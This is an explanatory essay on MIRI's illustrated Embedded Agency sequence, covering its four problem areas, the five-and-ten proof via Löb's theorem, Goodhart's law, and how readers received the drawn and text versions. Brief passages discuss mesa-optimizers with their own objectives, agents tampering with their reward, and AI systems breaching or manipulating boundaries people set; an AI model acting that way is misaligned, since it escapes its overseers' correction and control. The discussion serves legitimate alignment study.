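# The illustrated Embedded Agency sequence as a model for explaining alignment research

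## What Embedded Agency explains and how its authors framed it

*Embedded Agency* introduces a branch of AI safety research. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski published it in October and November 2018, when both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. It exists as a series of short hand-drawn posts (the drawn version) and as a longer prose write-up (the text version). An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it acts on, smaller than that environment and made of the same stuff. Garrabrant and Demski argue that the best current theories of rational action assume a different kind of agent, and that nobody yet has a good theory of embedded agents.

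The work belongs to agent foundations, which seeks exact theories of how agents reason, make decisions and have goals, as groundwork for making AI safe. It is mostly mathematics and philosophy, and its examples tend to be very small, such as two banknotes or a game of rock-paper-scissors.

### Alexei and Emmy

Embedded Agency explains its ideas through two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function that takes in button presses and outputs pixels. He is smart enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game.

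Emmy is playing real life. Garrabrant wrote that Alexei can poke the universe and see what happens, whereas "Emmy is the universe poking itself." Her choice of action is part of the world she is trying to understand, and because she will take only one action, it is hard to say what makes it better than the others. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store a full model of it. She can alter herself, for better or worse. She is made of the same pieces as everything around her, so problems can start inside her own mind.

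For Alexei there is already an exact theory. AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes an ideal agent that sends out actions $a$ and gets back observations $o$ and rewards $r$. At step $k$, with a horizon at step $m$, it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

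The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum includes only the programs that would have produced exactly this history of observations and rewards, and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length $\ell(q)$. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent choosing its best action at each future step and averaging over what the environment might send back. The result is the action with the highest expected total reward.

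The agent appears nowhere in $q$. It and its environment exchange only actions, observations and rewards. AIXI is uncomputable, although every environment it considers is computable, so the agent has more computational power than its world. Garrabrant and Demski call such agents dualistic. They use AIXI as a foil but treat it with respect. Garrabrant says AIXI makes him feel he understands how Alexei works, and he wants the same understanding of Emmy.

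One commenter thought the foil unfair because Hutter had already proposed a computable AIXI, with limits on program length and running time, and such a program could sit inside the world it reasons about. The text version has something like a reply, in an argument between a theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. The theorist answers that the model is there to explain something that also matters for programs people do run. On this view, the trouble with AIXI is that it defines good reasoning using an agent far larger than its world, and Emmy faces problems that differ in kind from the one AIXI solves. That seems right at least for choice, since a time limit reduces the computation AIXI needs, but AIXI still treats its own actions as free inputs from outside.

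### Four problem areas

Decision theory, the first area, has trouble defining what would happen if an agent acted differently. An agent is usually supposed to work out what each available action would lead to and take the best. For the actions Emmy does not take, this requires a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if she took them. Suppose she knows her own source code and has worked out that she will turn left. The probability that she turns right is then zero, so the standard rule for conditional probability, $P(B\mid A)=P(A\wedge B)/P(A)$, has her divide zero by zero. (In a worse case, the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses the smaller of two banknotes for logically valid reasons.) One way to fix this is to have the agent occasionally act at random, so that it gains real experience of every action. This often works, but it can mislead an agent whose behavior others can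 predict. Suppose an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read her source code. She might benefit from a single random theft, because the interviewer could not foresee it, but she would not get the job if she were disposed to steal. Her experience of the random theft is therefore misleading evidence about whether to be someone who steals.

Embedded world-models are models of the world small enough to fit inside an agent that lives in it. Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of learning from evidence, starts with a collection of hypotheses and shifts trust towards those that predict well. Its strongest guarantees assume that the collection includes the truth. Emmy can't meet this condition, because a complete account of the world would include a complete account of her, which would already be as big as she is. (One reader objected that a fractal contains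 exact smaller copies of itself. Another replied that this requires infinite sets, and computers have finite memory.) If the collection doesn't include the truth, a Bayesian agent still predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may swing forever and its probabilities may mean little.

Rock-paper-scissors shows a problem that more memory would not solve. Emmy predicts rock and prepares to play paper. Her opponent foresees this and plays scissors, which makes her prediction false, and any other definite prediction would fail in the same way. Game theorists avoid this problem by having each player choose each move with probability one third. But to do this they divide the world into players and everything else, which is close to dualism again. A more recent device, the reflective oracle, gives random answers where a paradox would otherwise arise and lets theorists treat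 agents like any other computation, although those agents still need unlimited computing power.

Robust delegation is about handing work to a successor, which could be a tool, an AI system or the agent's own later self. The successor has to be more capable than its maker to be of much use, so the maker can't check it by predicting what it will do. People manage this informally, as when someone planning a drive to a new city settles the route and leaves the details to their future self. Formal versions keep failing in one of two ways. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts the output of its own reasoning falls into inconsistency, by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. One that trusts its future self for no reason can postpone a task forever, confident each day that it will do the task later. The successor's task is also hard, and the sequence compares it to helping a toddler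 achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler may be too confused to have goals in a strict sense, and would seem to want almost anything if asked the right questions. Because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once it is optimised, small errors in stating a goal grow as the successor gets better at pursuing it.

Subsystem alignment is the same worry applied to the agent's own parts. A house-building agent might assign one part of itself to the stairs. If that part cares only about stairs, it will eventually work against the rest of the house. If it cares about everything the whole agent cares about, it is a second house-builder, and dividing the work has gained nothing. Search is a more worrying source of such parts because it can produce them by accident. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find a mesa-optimizer, which is an optimiser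 with its own objective that arises inside a system found by search or training. The text version gives the example of a search for a good pizza-maker that finds something that likes kneading dough and chopping ingredients. Those likings led to good pizza in every case the search examined, but nothing ensures that they still will when conditions change.

Garrabrant warns against treating the four areas as separate. An embedded agent can improve itself because it has parts, and more than one thing could count as "me" because a large world has room for copies of it. Delegating is also hard to distinguish from continuing to act, since the agent's future self is another part of its environment.

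### The versions and the origin of the drawings

The first post went up on 29 October 2018, the day the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment, came out of beta. MIRI (2018) announced the two together. MIRI's blog led with the prose and linked to a "shorter illustrated version", while the forum put the drawings first and referred readers to the longer text. The afterword followed on 8 November. GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative front end for the discussion site LessWrong, dates the full text in a single post to 15 November and lists a reading time of 54 minutes. In a newsletter later that month, MIRI (2018) called the sequence its new core introduction to agent foundations.

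A lightly rewritten paper version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in February 2019. In August 2020, Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated all the versions, according to the index page for MIRI's *Embedded Agency*. Demski felt that the old text had sometimes only "gestured at an idea", according to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*. Readers in 2018 and 2019 were therefore reacting to a thinner text than the one now online, which matters when their reactions are used as evidence.

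Demski drew the pictures for Embedded Agency, which uses a format he had tried earlier in 2018 to explain a whole research agenda. He had given a talk to an online AI safety reading group run by Sören Elverlin, and had drawn all the slides by hand because, he explained, "powerpoint is boring". Ben Pace of the LessWrong team formatted the slides as a post, "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated". The post is about how a reasoner can hold probabilities about mathematical statements without letting someone else push them up and down at will by choosing which theorems to prove to it. This technical problem is close to the central concerns of the later sequence, and MIRI lists the slides among the references for embedded world-models.

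### One mystery instead of a list

Most of the problems in Embedded Agency were old. In a comment under the first post, Garrabrant described it as "basically a refactoring of Agent Foundations", using the programmers' term for reorganising code without changing what it does. He said MIRI had previously presented its problems as things it wished it understood about aligning AI, and was now presenting them as a central mystery of the universe, together with a number of things nobody understands about it. The paper version repeats the point in its conclusion.

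The earlier technical agenda was by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. Its largest part, "highly reliable agent design", covered logical uncertainty (beliefs about the consequences of what one already knows), naturalized induction (learning about a world that contains the learner), decision theory, and Vingean reflection (trusting a successor one can't predict). The agenda also included value learning and corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to accept correction). A newcomer could understand every item and still wonder why the same few people worked on all of them. Embedded Agency puts logical uncertainty and naturalized induction under embedded world-models, and Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility under robust delegation. Decision theory keeps its name, and subsystem alignment is the main addition. Each heading now corresponds to something the reader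 already knows about Emmy, and the topics are studied together because they are all problems she faces.

Some readers questioned whether embeddedness unifies all the problems in the sequence. One pointed out that a dualistic agent could also have an ontological crisis, in which an agent discovers that the things it values don't exist in its improved picture of the world. Another brought up a version of AIXI built on reflective oracles. It can reason about a world that contains agents like itself, which makes it embedded in one important sense, yet it has unlimited computing power, and the sequence treats embedded agents as limited by definition. Being part of the world and being limited may therefore be separate problems that usually occur together. A sympathetic commenter described the sequence as a "giant grab bag" of anomalies with embeddedness as a common thread, and added that one deep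 insight might resolve several at once. A loose connection is enough to make the problems memorable, but solving several with one insight would require a closer one, and the drawings can't show whether it exists.

MIRI also changed the name. It had been using "naturalized agency", after the philosophical project of explaining things like knowledge in terms of the natural world. Computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant, and the answer was always "embedded", so MIRI switched to that. The new name has also caused confusion. Some readers took it for "embodied", and the robots in the drawings probably added to the confusion, although the argument applies equally to a program with no body that runs on ordinary hardware. A Russian translator asked whether "embedded" meant the way the integers sit inside the real numbers or the way a graphics chip sits inside a laptop, and leaned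 towards the laptop, which fits the argument better.

### Curiosity before danger

People who worked on these problems had usually justified them by the risk from AI. That justification doesn't appear until the last post of the sequence, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), where Garrabrant says he has been presenting the research as an intellectual puzzle and not as an "instrumental strategy". One reason he gives is that he did not want to get into the long arguments about whether AI safety needs these particular insights.

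Garrabrant's more interesting reason is that the safety framing had misled people. When readers are told that a problem matters for safety, they look for a direct link between it and some specific disaster, and he mostly had no such link in mind. He did not expect a future system to cause harm by being "too Bayesian", or expect anyone to write one in second-order logic. He claimed more broadly that the basic concepts people use to think about agency break down when the agent is part of its world, and that it would be bad if developers were still relying on those concepts while building powerful optimisers. He doubted that ordinary progress in AI would fix this, since evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, which required no understanding of agency.

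He also thought curiosity was good for the research itself, because someone in a hurry to be useful tends to rely on whatever shaky premises are available, while a curious person goes back and checks them. This is plausible as advice on working habits, though he offers no evidence for it. He also writes in the afterword that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for choosing these problems.

With this choice, a reader who thinks fears about AI are overblown can still follow Emmy's difficulties and judge whether they are real. But the same reader can finish the main posts with no idea how much the difficulties matter. Wei Dai, who proposed one of the decision theories that the sequence discusses, raised this problem in a comment under the first post, asking what percentage of the alignment problem Embedded Agency represents and what the other major chunks are.

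Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations team, gave no percentage because he worried that people would read any figure as an official position or a defence of his own research. Instead, he said that agent foundations relates to other alignment work roughly as science relates to engineering. Other researchers draw up a plan for safe AI, look for flaws and try to fix them. His group tries to build up understanding until, with luck, the problem looks easier. He illustrated this with a story from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about a puzzle in which simple robots must traverse an arbitrary maze. Hubinger guessed at solutions and patched them when he found counterexamples, while Garrabrant proved everything he could about the system until one of his results was a solution. Asked about the other major chunks, Garrabrant said, "That is what I am trying to figure out."

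The reply is consistent, since someone who works forward from confusion can't list what remains to be done, but it is not much help to a person deciding what to work on or fund. Garrabrant did give one practical condition, which was that he thought such work more likely to produce results if advanced AI was still a long way away. Any introduction to the agenda should include this condition, but neither the opening post nor the afterword mentions it.

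People have since begun to use talk of confusion as an argument. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by someone who works in the field, describes its title phrase as a way to signal membership in the research culture around MIRI. According to the essay, people usually use the phrase to argue for delaying AI development until certain mathematical research is done. The author labels the piece speculation, and it may be unfair to some of the people it describes. But the case for delay depends on how much AI safety depends on solving these puzzles, a debate Garrabrant chose to leave out.

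## Turning a technical argument into drawings

The drawn version has to explain technical arguments, some of which depend on formal logic or statistics. Two of them show how far pictures can help: the five-and-ten problem, where the difficulty lies in a proof, and Goodhart's law, where much of the difficulty lies in the shape of a graph.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill should obviously take the $10. *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the second of the illustrated posts, describes a program that looks sensible but takes the $5, and would do so no matter how much time it had to compute.

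A picture can introduce this choice at once, because everyone knows what a banknote is. The drawn post also gives the agent's confusion a visible form, as gears in a robot's brain that are supposed to be stuck. They represent what happens when the agent tries to imagine an action it knows it won't take. The actual fault is the division by zero, and a reader needs the formula to see that. (A commenter, tenthkrige, pointed out that the gears as drawn would turn just fine.)

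The program itself needs symbols, with $A()$ for the agent's output and $U()$ for the universe's. The agent and the universe can each refer to the other's source code, and the universe returns whatever the agent chose. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof that taking 5 yields $x$, that taking 10 yields $y$, and that $x>y$, where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Since $5 is not better than $10, one would expect the search to fail.

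It succeeds because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$. In symbols, this is $\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$, where $\Box$ means "it is provable that". So a system can prove that its proofs of a statement are trustworthy only if it can already prove the statement, although one might expect it to trust its own proofs automatically.

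Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$.
2. A long enough search finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever follows, so the second half of $P$ is true too.
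5. So if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true. The agent knows its own code and can work through steps 1 to 4 itself, which means it can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove $P$.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

"If I take $10, I get $0" is therefore true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. "If I take $10, I get $10" is true for the same reason, and the agent can prove it too, but nothing in its code makes it act on that proof. MIRI calls the proof of the first statement a spurious proof.

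An artist could draw steps 2 and 3 because they are events. Step 4 depends on a convention about the word "if", and steps 5 and 6 depend on the difference between a statement being true and being provable, which a drawing of a robot holding a banknote can't show. tenthkrige also got lost here, reporting that the leap from Löb's theorem to the agent's mistake felt larger than any other in the post. Rohin Shah (2018) summarised the result without mentioning Löb in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, part of a weekly digest of alignment research. Shah wrote that the agent can prove that taking $10 would get it $0, and that this is true because it took the $5. This summary is much easier to follow, but it leaves out how the agent came to take the $5.

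Symbols can also confuse readers. In the text explaining step 4, MIRI writes that a false statement implies everything, "including the universe outputting 5". A commenter under the drawn post pointed out that the proof needs the universe to output 0 there, though the text still has 5. The remark is true with either number, but only 0 helps a reader follow the proof.

Another reader, Jozdien, asked why the same trick doesn't work in favor of the $10. Demski answered that the code checks for a proof in favor of the $5 first. MIRI admits in the text that it "slightly cheated" here. A fairer agent would accept any proof about which action is better and look at short proofs first. In this simple world it would take the $10, because the sensible proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and unlike sensible proofs, they don't get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict,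 so in a complicated enough world the agent would find a spurious proof first.

Ian Televan questioned whether the program was making a mistake, since nobody had told it to maximise anything. Demski replied that a designer who had never heard of spurious proofs could easily write such an agent, and that someone had once seriously proposed something like it. He added that a fairly good fix for this type of agent is to search for the proof with the highest payoff instead of stopping at the first one. That version fails on a different puzzle called Troll Bridge.

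### Why random actions are not enough

According to MIRI, the five-and-ten problem can persist even when an agent can't be certain what it will do because its hardware might fail. If the agent is 95% sure it faces the problem, the whole problem can still occur within that 95%. Uncertainty can also give an agent bad reasons for acting. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right then looks terrible because the agent associates it with being broken, and it may keep going left for that reason alone.

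Occasional random action, which researchers call epsilon-exploration, works only if the agent can't foresee when it will happen. If it could, it might treat those moments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Even if the agent can't foresee them, the would-be security guard's problem remains, because doing something once at random can have different results from doing it habitually. Readers can follow this objection through her story without any symbols, so this part of the argument suits a drawing.

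The comments under the drawn post take the objection further, in an exchange that would be hard to draw even in part. Garrabrant noted that an agent exploring in the real world will sometimes try things it can't undo, such as shutting itself off. A commenter called Gurkenglas proposed giving every action an infinitely small chance, enough to avoid dividing by zero but too small to matter. Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent has a twin running the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even if the agent disregards every proof about its own choice, it can still prove that its twin takes the $5, so the bad reasoning returns through proofs about the twin. Gurkenglas did not accept this, because the twin would have the same infinitely small chance of doing something else, and the exchange ended there.

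### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law is better suited to pictures because it describes two quantities that move together until someone optimizes for one of them. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the text version of the fourth post, distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect. In the table, the proxy is what someone measures and the goal is what they want.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
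|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest score also selects for error. | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Strong selection reaches cases far outside the range where proxy and goal went together. | The tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Proxy and goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. | Carrying an umbrella to make it rain |
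| Adversarial | Other agents manipulate the proxy for their own ends. | Aspiring players who lie about their height |

Numbers make the regressional kind clearer. The following example is not from the sequence. Each option has a true value $V$, and a measurement adds an error $N$. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. One option measures 3. Since value and error have the same distribution, neither is more likely to be responsible for the high score, and on average each contributes half:

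$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+N=3]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}\times 3=\frac{1}{1+1}\times 3=1.5$$

Anyone who picks this option expecting 3 will probably be disappointed. It is still the right pick, because an option that measures 2 has an expected value of only 1.

The sequence makes the same point with two hand-drawn graphs, one for the "unbiased estimate" and one for the "Bayes estimate". A reader called Chris_Leong commented on the drawn post, *Robust Delegation* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), to ask what the unbiased estimate was unbiased about. In the example above, the raw measurement is unbiased because repeated measurements of an option worth 1.5 would average 1.5. But the options that measure 3 also have an average true value of 1.5, and the Bayes estimate is this second average. On a graph of true value against measurement, the first average is taken along a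 horizontal strip and the second along a vertical one. A picture can show this well if the writer says which strip to look at.

A picture helps less with the size of the correction. Another reader, rk, replied to Chris_Leong with an example in which the error is either plus 1 or minus 1, with even odds, so it also has mean 0 and variance 1. An option that measures 3 must then be worth either 2 or 4, and 2 is about 400 times as likely, so the expected value is about 2.0 instead of 1.5. The correction can even reverse a choice. In MIRI's example, the true values have variance 1 and the error is plus or minus 10. If the true values center on zero, an option that measures −8 is almost certainly worth 2 and one that measures 11 is almost certainly worth 1, so the option with the lower measurement is better.

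Extremal Goodhart is easier to draw, because a graph can show a trend that holds over the ordinary range and breaks outside it. The sequence also draws a possible remedy, the quantilizer, which is an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $f$ of a set of options people have reason to trust, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If the average error over the whole set is at most $c$, the average error in the top fraction is at most $c/f$, since in the worst case all the error is there. With $c=0.01$, the bound is 0.1 when the agent picks from the top 10% and 1 when it picks from the top 1%.

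The drawings present the argument one step at a time, and their captions alone nearly cover it. But a graph always shows a particular case, which can make the method look better than it is. According to the text beside one graph, its fraction is "judiciously chosen" and keeps most of the probability on typical options. Harder questions, such as where a trusted set of options would come from, also have to go in the text.

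A graph can mislead readers about causal Goodhart. A chart shows that rain and umbrellas go together, but it would look the same if umbrellas caused rain. The difference appears only when someone intervenes, so the explanation needs a counterfactual, which takes the reader back to decision theory. Adversarial Goodhart is hard to see because a clever adversary waits until testing is over.

### What the drawn version leaves out

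When Demski expanded the sequence in 2020, *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* marked several of the new passages "Text versions only". Three of them are comparisons with ordinary human life, which readers might have expected the friendlier illustrated version to include. One compares handing work to a successor with royal succession, and another notes that people cope perfectly well with uncertainty about what follows from what they know.

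The most useful of the three is about the banknotes. In 2018 a reader of MIRI's blog, Konstantin Surkov, objected that any human takes the $10 without difficulty, and asked what part of this nobody could formalise. Demski replied that a person who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about the world in which she takes the $5, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she is taking the $10 anyway. A formal agent can have equally absurd ideas about the $10 while it takes the $5, and those ideas keep it from noticing its mistake. The reply is now in MIRI's text almost word for word. Many newcomers will think of Surkov's objection, and those who read only the drawn version won't find the answer.

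Readers disagreed about which version was easier to read. Shmi, commenting on the drawn *Robust Delegation*, said the handwriting made each post more readable. Another commenter, under the first post, thanked the authors for the text version because it was "much easier to read". A third reader said the sequence gave them their first real understanding of MIRI's research, but would have preferred to nominate the text version for a review of the year's best posts because it had everything in one place.

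### The repairs of 2020

Demski's complaint that the old version often only gestured at an idea applied to the words at least as much as to the pictures. The new text introduces the five-and-ten problem more slowly, explaining counterfactuals about one's own actions before the banknotes appear. It also gives a better reason why an agent might know its own action. The old text had suggested that the agent might be planning ahead or reasoning about a game. In the new text, a smart enough agent with access to its source code can always work out how it would behave. Without some such reason, a reader can dismiss the puzzle by denying that agents know what they will do. Random exploration, previously covered in a few sentences, now has its own section.

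Some of the repairs changed the substance. According to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, the Goodhart discussion had presented Bayes estimates as "the end of the story" for regressional Goodhart. Demski withdrew this because such estimates are often too hard to compute and can be trusted only if the agent's hypotheses include the truth. He also corrected the equation for the Bayes estimate, in which two symbols were swapped in the text versions. He rewrote the discussion of extremal Goodhart at length and moved it next to the regressional kind so that readers could compare them. The move lost a small advantage of the old order (regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial), which was also roughly the order in which the four kinds start to appear as optimisation gets stronger. The text now has to point that out separately.

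Demski added and altered many illustrations at the same time, but most of the listed changes are to the explanation, and drawing skill alone could not have produced them. The announcement links to a comparison that shows every change to the blog text, but it mentions only that many of the pictures are new or "tweaked", so a returning reader can't easily find out which ones.

### Heavy files and unsearchable words

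The drawings' file sizes caused trouble from the first day. The LessWrong team had uploaded the images as Demski supplied them, almost uncompressed. After a reader raised the problem, a team member found that compression could make the files about five times smaller with no significant loss of quality. A commenter who put the total for the first post at 3.4 MB suggested also changing the file format, which cut one image from about 360 KB to 250 KB. The team couldn't just reduce the images' dimensions, because images have to be larger to look sharp on high-resolution screens.

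Even with smaller files, software still couldn't read the words inside the images as text. LessWrong lists the drawn *Robust Delegation* as a "1 min read", apparently because the site can't count handwritten words, though one reader called it the longest and densest post so far and recommended reading it a couple of times. Another reader, who wanted to dispute a paragraph of the first post, quoted it from MIRI's blog. Search engines also have trouble with handwritten words, and the full text was posted on the forum partly to make it easier to find. When Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, published drawn posts of his own, readers wrote transcripts and image descriptions for them.

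### Deciding what to draw

Characters and situations are the safest things to draw, followed by graphs whose shape is the point. Maps of a subject are useful but riskier. MIRI's paper version keeps a picture of the four problem areas and their parts, and a reader of the first post praised the color-coding that tied the topics together. But a diagram with four groups suggests four separate problems, a reading Garrabrant warns against.

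Putting examples side by side can mislead in the same way. *Decision Theory* originally offered "What if the sun suddenly went out?" and "What if 2+2=3?" as two examples of counterfactuals. A commenter called tremble could easily imagine the first but was not sure what the second would mean, and asked whether treating them alike was a deliberate simplification. A writer who draws two examples side by side should probably explain in a sentence how they differ.

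Conditions, definitions, and any step that depends on the difference between "true" and "provable" belong in prose, as does anything readers are likely to quote or argue with.

A separate text version makes the words searchable, but someone then has to maintain two documents. When Garrabrant wanted to stress that an agent's future self is just another part of its environment, Demski had to add the note to both. The faulty equation was in only one of them. MIRI's own text version keeps many of the drawings and puts typed words around them. A writer with time for only one version could start with this format, since readers can search and quote the words, and each graph is next to the sentences that qualify it.

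## Checking whether readers understood it

Nobody seems to have tested what readers learned from Embedded Agency. The evidence comes from a newsletter, some reviews, a vote and a few arguments in comment threads. Most of it shows that people liked the sequence or felt they understood it. It is harder to find out whether they could apply its ideas to a case it doesn't cover, since someone can easily enjoy an explanation and feel they understand it without being able to do that.

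### A reader who argued back

The most detailed early response came from Rohin Shah's newsletter. On 5 November 2018, a week after the first post went up, Shah called it "intuitive and easy to understand" and strongly recommended reading it in full. He hardly summarised it because, he wrote, it was already a good summary.

In the same issue, Shah told subscribers to treat every post in the Alignment Forum's three launch sequences as though he had highlighted it, since he expected that he would otherwise end up highlighting them all. The instruction was therefore not special praise for Embedded Agency. The other two sequences were on iterated amplification (a proposal for training AI on hard tasks by breaking them into easier ones) and value learning (working out what people want, for instance from their behavior). Shah was putting together the value learning sequence himself.

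Shah's summaries are better evidence that he understood the sequence than his praise is. Over two weekly issues of his newsletter, he restated each post's argument in his own words and tried to connect it to things he already knew. For example, the sequence explains that an embedded agent needs models of the world at several levels of detail, and that these can conflict. Shah compared this to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act at more than one level, and noted that the sequence focused more on the conflicts than on how to learn the models.

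Shah also disagreed with the sequence in places. On decision theory, he doubted that a "correct" counterfactual exists. People can easily imagine taking the $10 but can't really imagine 2+2=3, and they disagree about what would happen if drugs were legal, partly because they haven't settled whether public opinion would have changed too. Shah suspected that people build causal models of some parts of the world, especially their own actions, and that arguments about the right counterfactual are really arguments about those models. He admitted that this account would not easily handle puzzles in which someone has predicted the agent's choice, and he labelled the passage "ramblings". The sequence allows for the possibility he raised, but points out that people still manage to weigh up actions they won't take, and that how they do this needs explaining.

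A week later Shah objected to the argument about subsystems. The stair-builder harms the rest of the house only if it keeps pursuing better stairs without limit, and he replied that a subagent need not have long-term goals. It could work for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. When he writes his newsletter, for example, he just aims to write a good one, without thinking about how it serves his wider goals, yet he doesn't keep rechecking every word right up to the moment he sends it. He agreed quite strongly with the other half of that post, on mesa-optimizers.

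His broadest doubt was about the research programme. He liked the idea of research driven by curiosity, but he was less confident than he thought MIRI was that anyone could write down a clean theory of embedded agents, because intelligence might depend a good deal on its environment. He thought reasonable people could disagree about this, and he did not want MIRI's researchers to switch to applied work.

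Shah found the opening post clear, understood the sequence well enough to find an assumption in it, and doubted that the research would reach its goal. But he already worked on AI alignment, so we can't infer much from his response about how well a newcomer would understand the sequence.

### First place in a small vote

LessWrong's moderators "curated" the opening post, meaning they chose to promote it on the site. The moderator who announced this said the sequence might contain their favorite posts of the past year, partly because the drawings made certain things easy to explain.

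Readers left more praise in the comments under the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, when LessWrong reviewed the best posts of 2018. One reviewer described it as "the friendliest explanation to MIRI's research agenda" then available. Another said it was the first thing they had read on AI alignment that seemed to address the right questions. The reader who would rather have nominated the text version wrote "I felt I understood MIRI's research", which claims only a feeling of understanding. The strongest claim came from a reader who said the sequence's terms and concepts had become "a key part of my basic intellectual toolkit". This reader used them to describe why complex problems in game theory are poorly specified, but gave no example.

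A comment on LessWrong's copy of the post is more informative. The commenter had seen people on the site discuss puzzles in decision theory for years, and now saw them as direct consequences of agents being part of their environments. This reader correctly stated the sequence's argument and applied it to material they already knew. Another reader, a novelist doing research with no technical background, found the sequence "pretty easy to follow", but it is hard to say how much they understood without knowing whether they followed the parts on Löb's theorem.

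The opening post then came first in the vote. *2018 Review* reports that 59 of 430 eligible voters took part and that 75 posts were in the running. Each voter had 500 points, and a stronger vote for a single post used disproportionately more of them. The median post had 17 voters. A few moderate votes from two or three people could move a post about ten places, although the organisers thought the posts at the very top were very unlikely to have ended up much lower.

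For half the voting period, the ballot mistakenly listed posts with the fewest nominations first, and posts near the top of the list drew 15 to 30% more voters. An error in the formula also let voters cast slightly too many negative votes. Neither mistake is likely to have decided first place. The low turnout matters more, because the people who vote in such a review are probably the most committed readers.

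Second place went to "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a prose piece by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that explains MIRI's research through an analogy with rocketry. MIRI lists it in the bibliography of Embedded Agency. An illustrated introduction and a prose introduction to the same research therefore finished next to each other, which suggests that voters may have cared more about the subject than the format.

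Demski's other entries allow a closer comparison. His prose post "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" came sixth overall. "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated", the hand-drawn talk from earlier in 2018, missed the top 15 and came eighth among the 20 posts about AI. It was the only post in the vote that nobody voted against. Readers evidently liked it, but they ranked the prose post higher.

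Votes may also reflect agreement with a post's conclusions. One person used 465 of their 500 points to vote down "Realism about rationality", an essay arguing against expecting a clean mathematical theory of rationality. Shah had cited the essay to explain his doubts about MIRI's programme. A voter who felt this strongly about the essay's conclusion might well have voted for Embedded Agency because of the side it takes in that debate.

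### What some readers thought the point was

Readers' attempts to restate the sequence reveal more about their understanding than their ratings do. One enthusiastic commenter proposed the name "embedded environment", arguing that the environment is within the agent. The commenter reasoned that a laptop is as much a part of me as my thoughts are, since I can observe both, and believed this was equivalent to the original idea. Someone replied that this would apply just as well to Alexei, the video game player, so it could not be what separates him from Emmy. The commenter had accepted that the line between agent and world is artificial, but had missed the contrast the two characters are meant to explain.

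In a 2021 thread, a person who had followed MIRI's research for a decade asked whether anyone had ever explained concretely how agent foundations would help with alignment. (Wei Dai had asked a related question on the sequence's first post.) A commenter replied that developers currently leave much of an AI system's design to an automatic search, which produces systems that nobody understands. A better theory of how optimisation works, the commenter said, might let them leave less to the search and build something easier to inspect. The questioner was grateful, and surprised because they had thought Embedded Agency was an attempt to stop optimisers from "behaving wildly" once they start interacting with themselves.

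The commenter then restated what they saw as the core point, which is that existing theories fail once they have to include the agent, and that this shows the theories are wrong. On this reading, the possibility that a clever agent will go haywire when it starts to think about itself is a secondary worry. This fits what Garrabrant wrote in the afterword, but the commenter was not a researcher and warned that Garrabrant might disagree. Someone who knew the field still needed this explanation three years after publication. The main posts don't say what solving the problems would be good for, so readers have to guess, and it is natural to guess that the aim is to prevent a danger.

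In a later exchange, two readers used the term "embedded agency" in different senses. One had claimed several times that pretraining from human feedback avoids the problem of embedded agency. This training method brings human preferences into the first stage of a model's training, using data that people choose in advance, so the model has no chance to tamper with the data. The other reader knew the sequence well and could not see the connection. To the second reader, the problem was that theories of agency put the agent outside the world, while real agents are inside it. The first reader meant that an AI system can breach or manipulate any boundary people draw around it.

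Choosing a different training method could reduce the danger the first reader had in mind, but the gap in theory that the second reader meant would remain however anyone trained a model. The sequence supports the second reader's definition. The first reader's definition may have come from the sequence's discussion of agents that tamper with their own reward.

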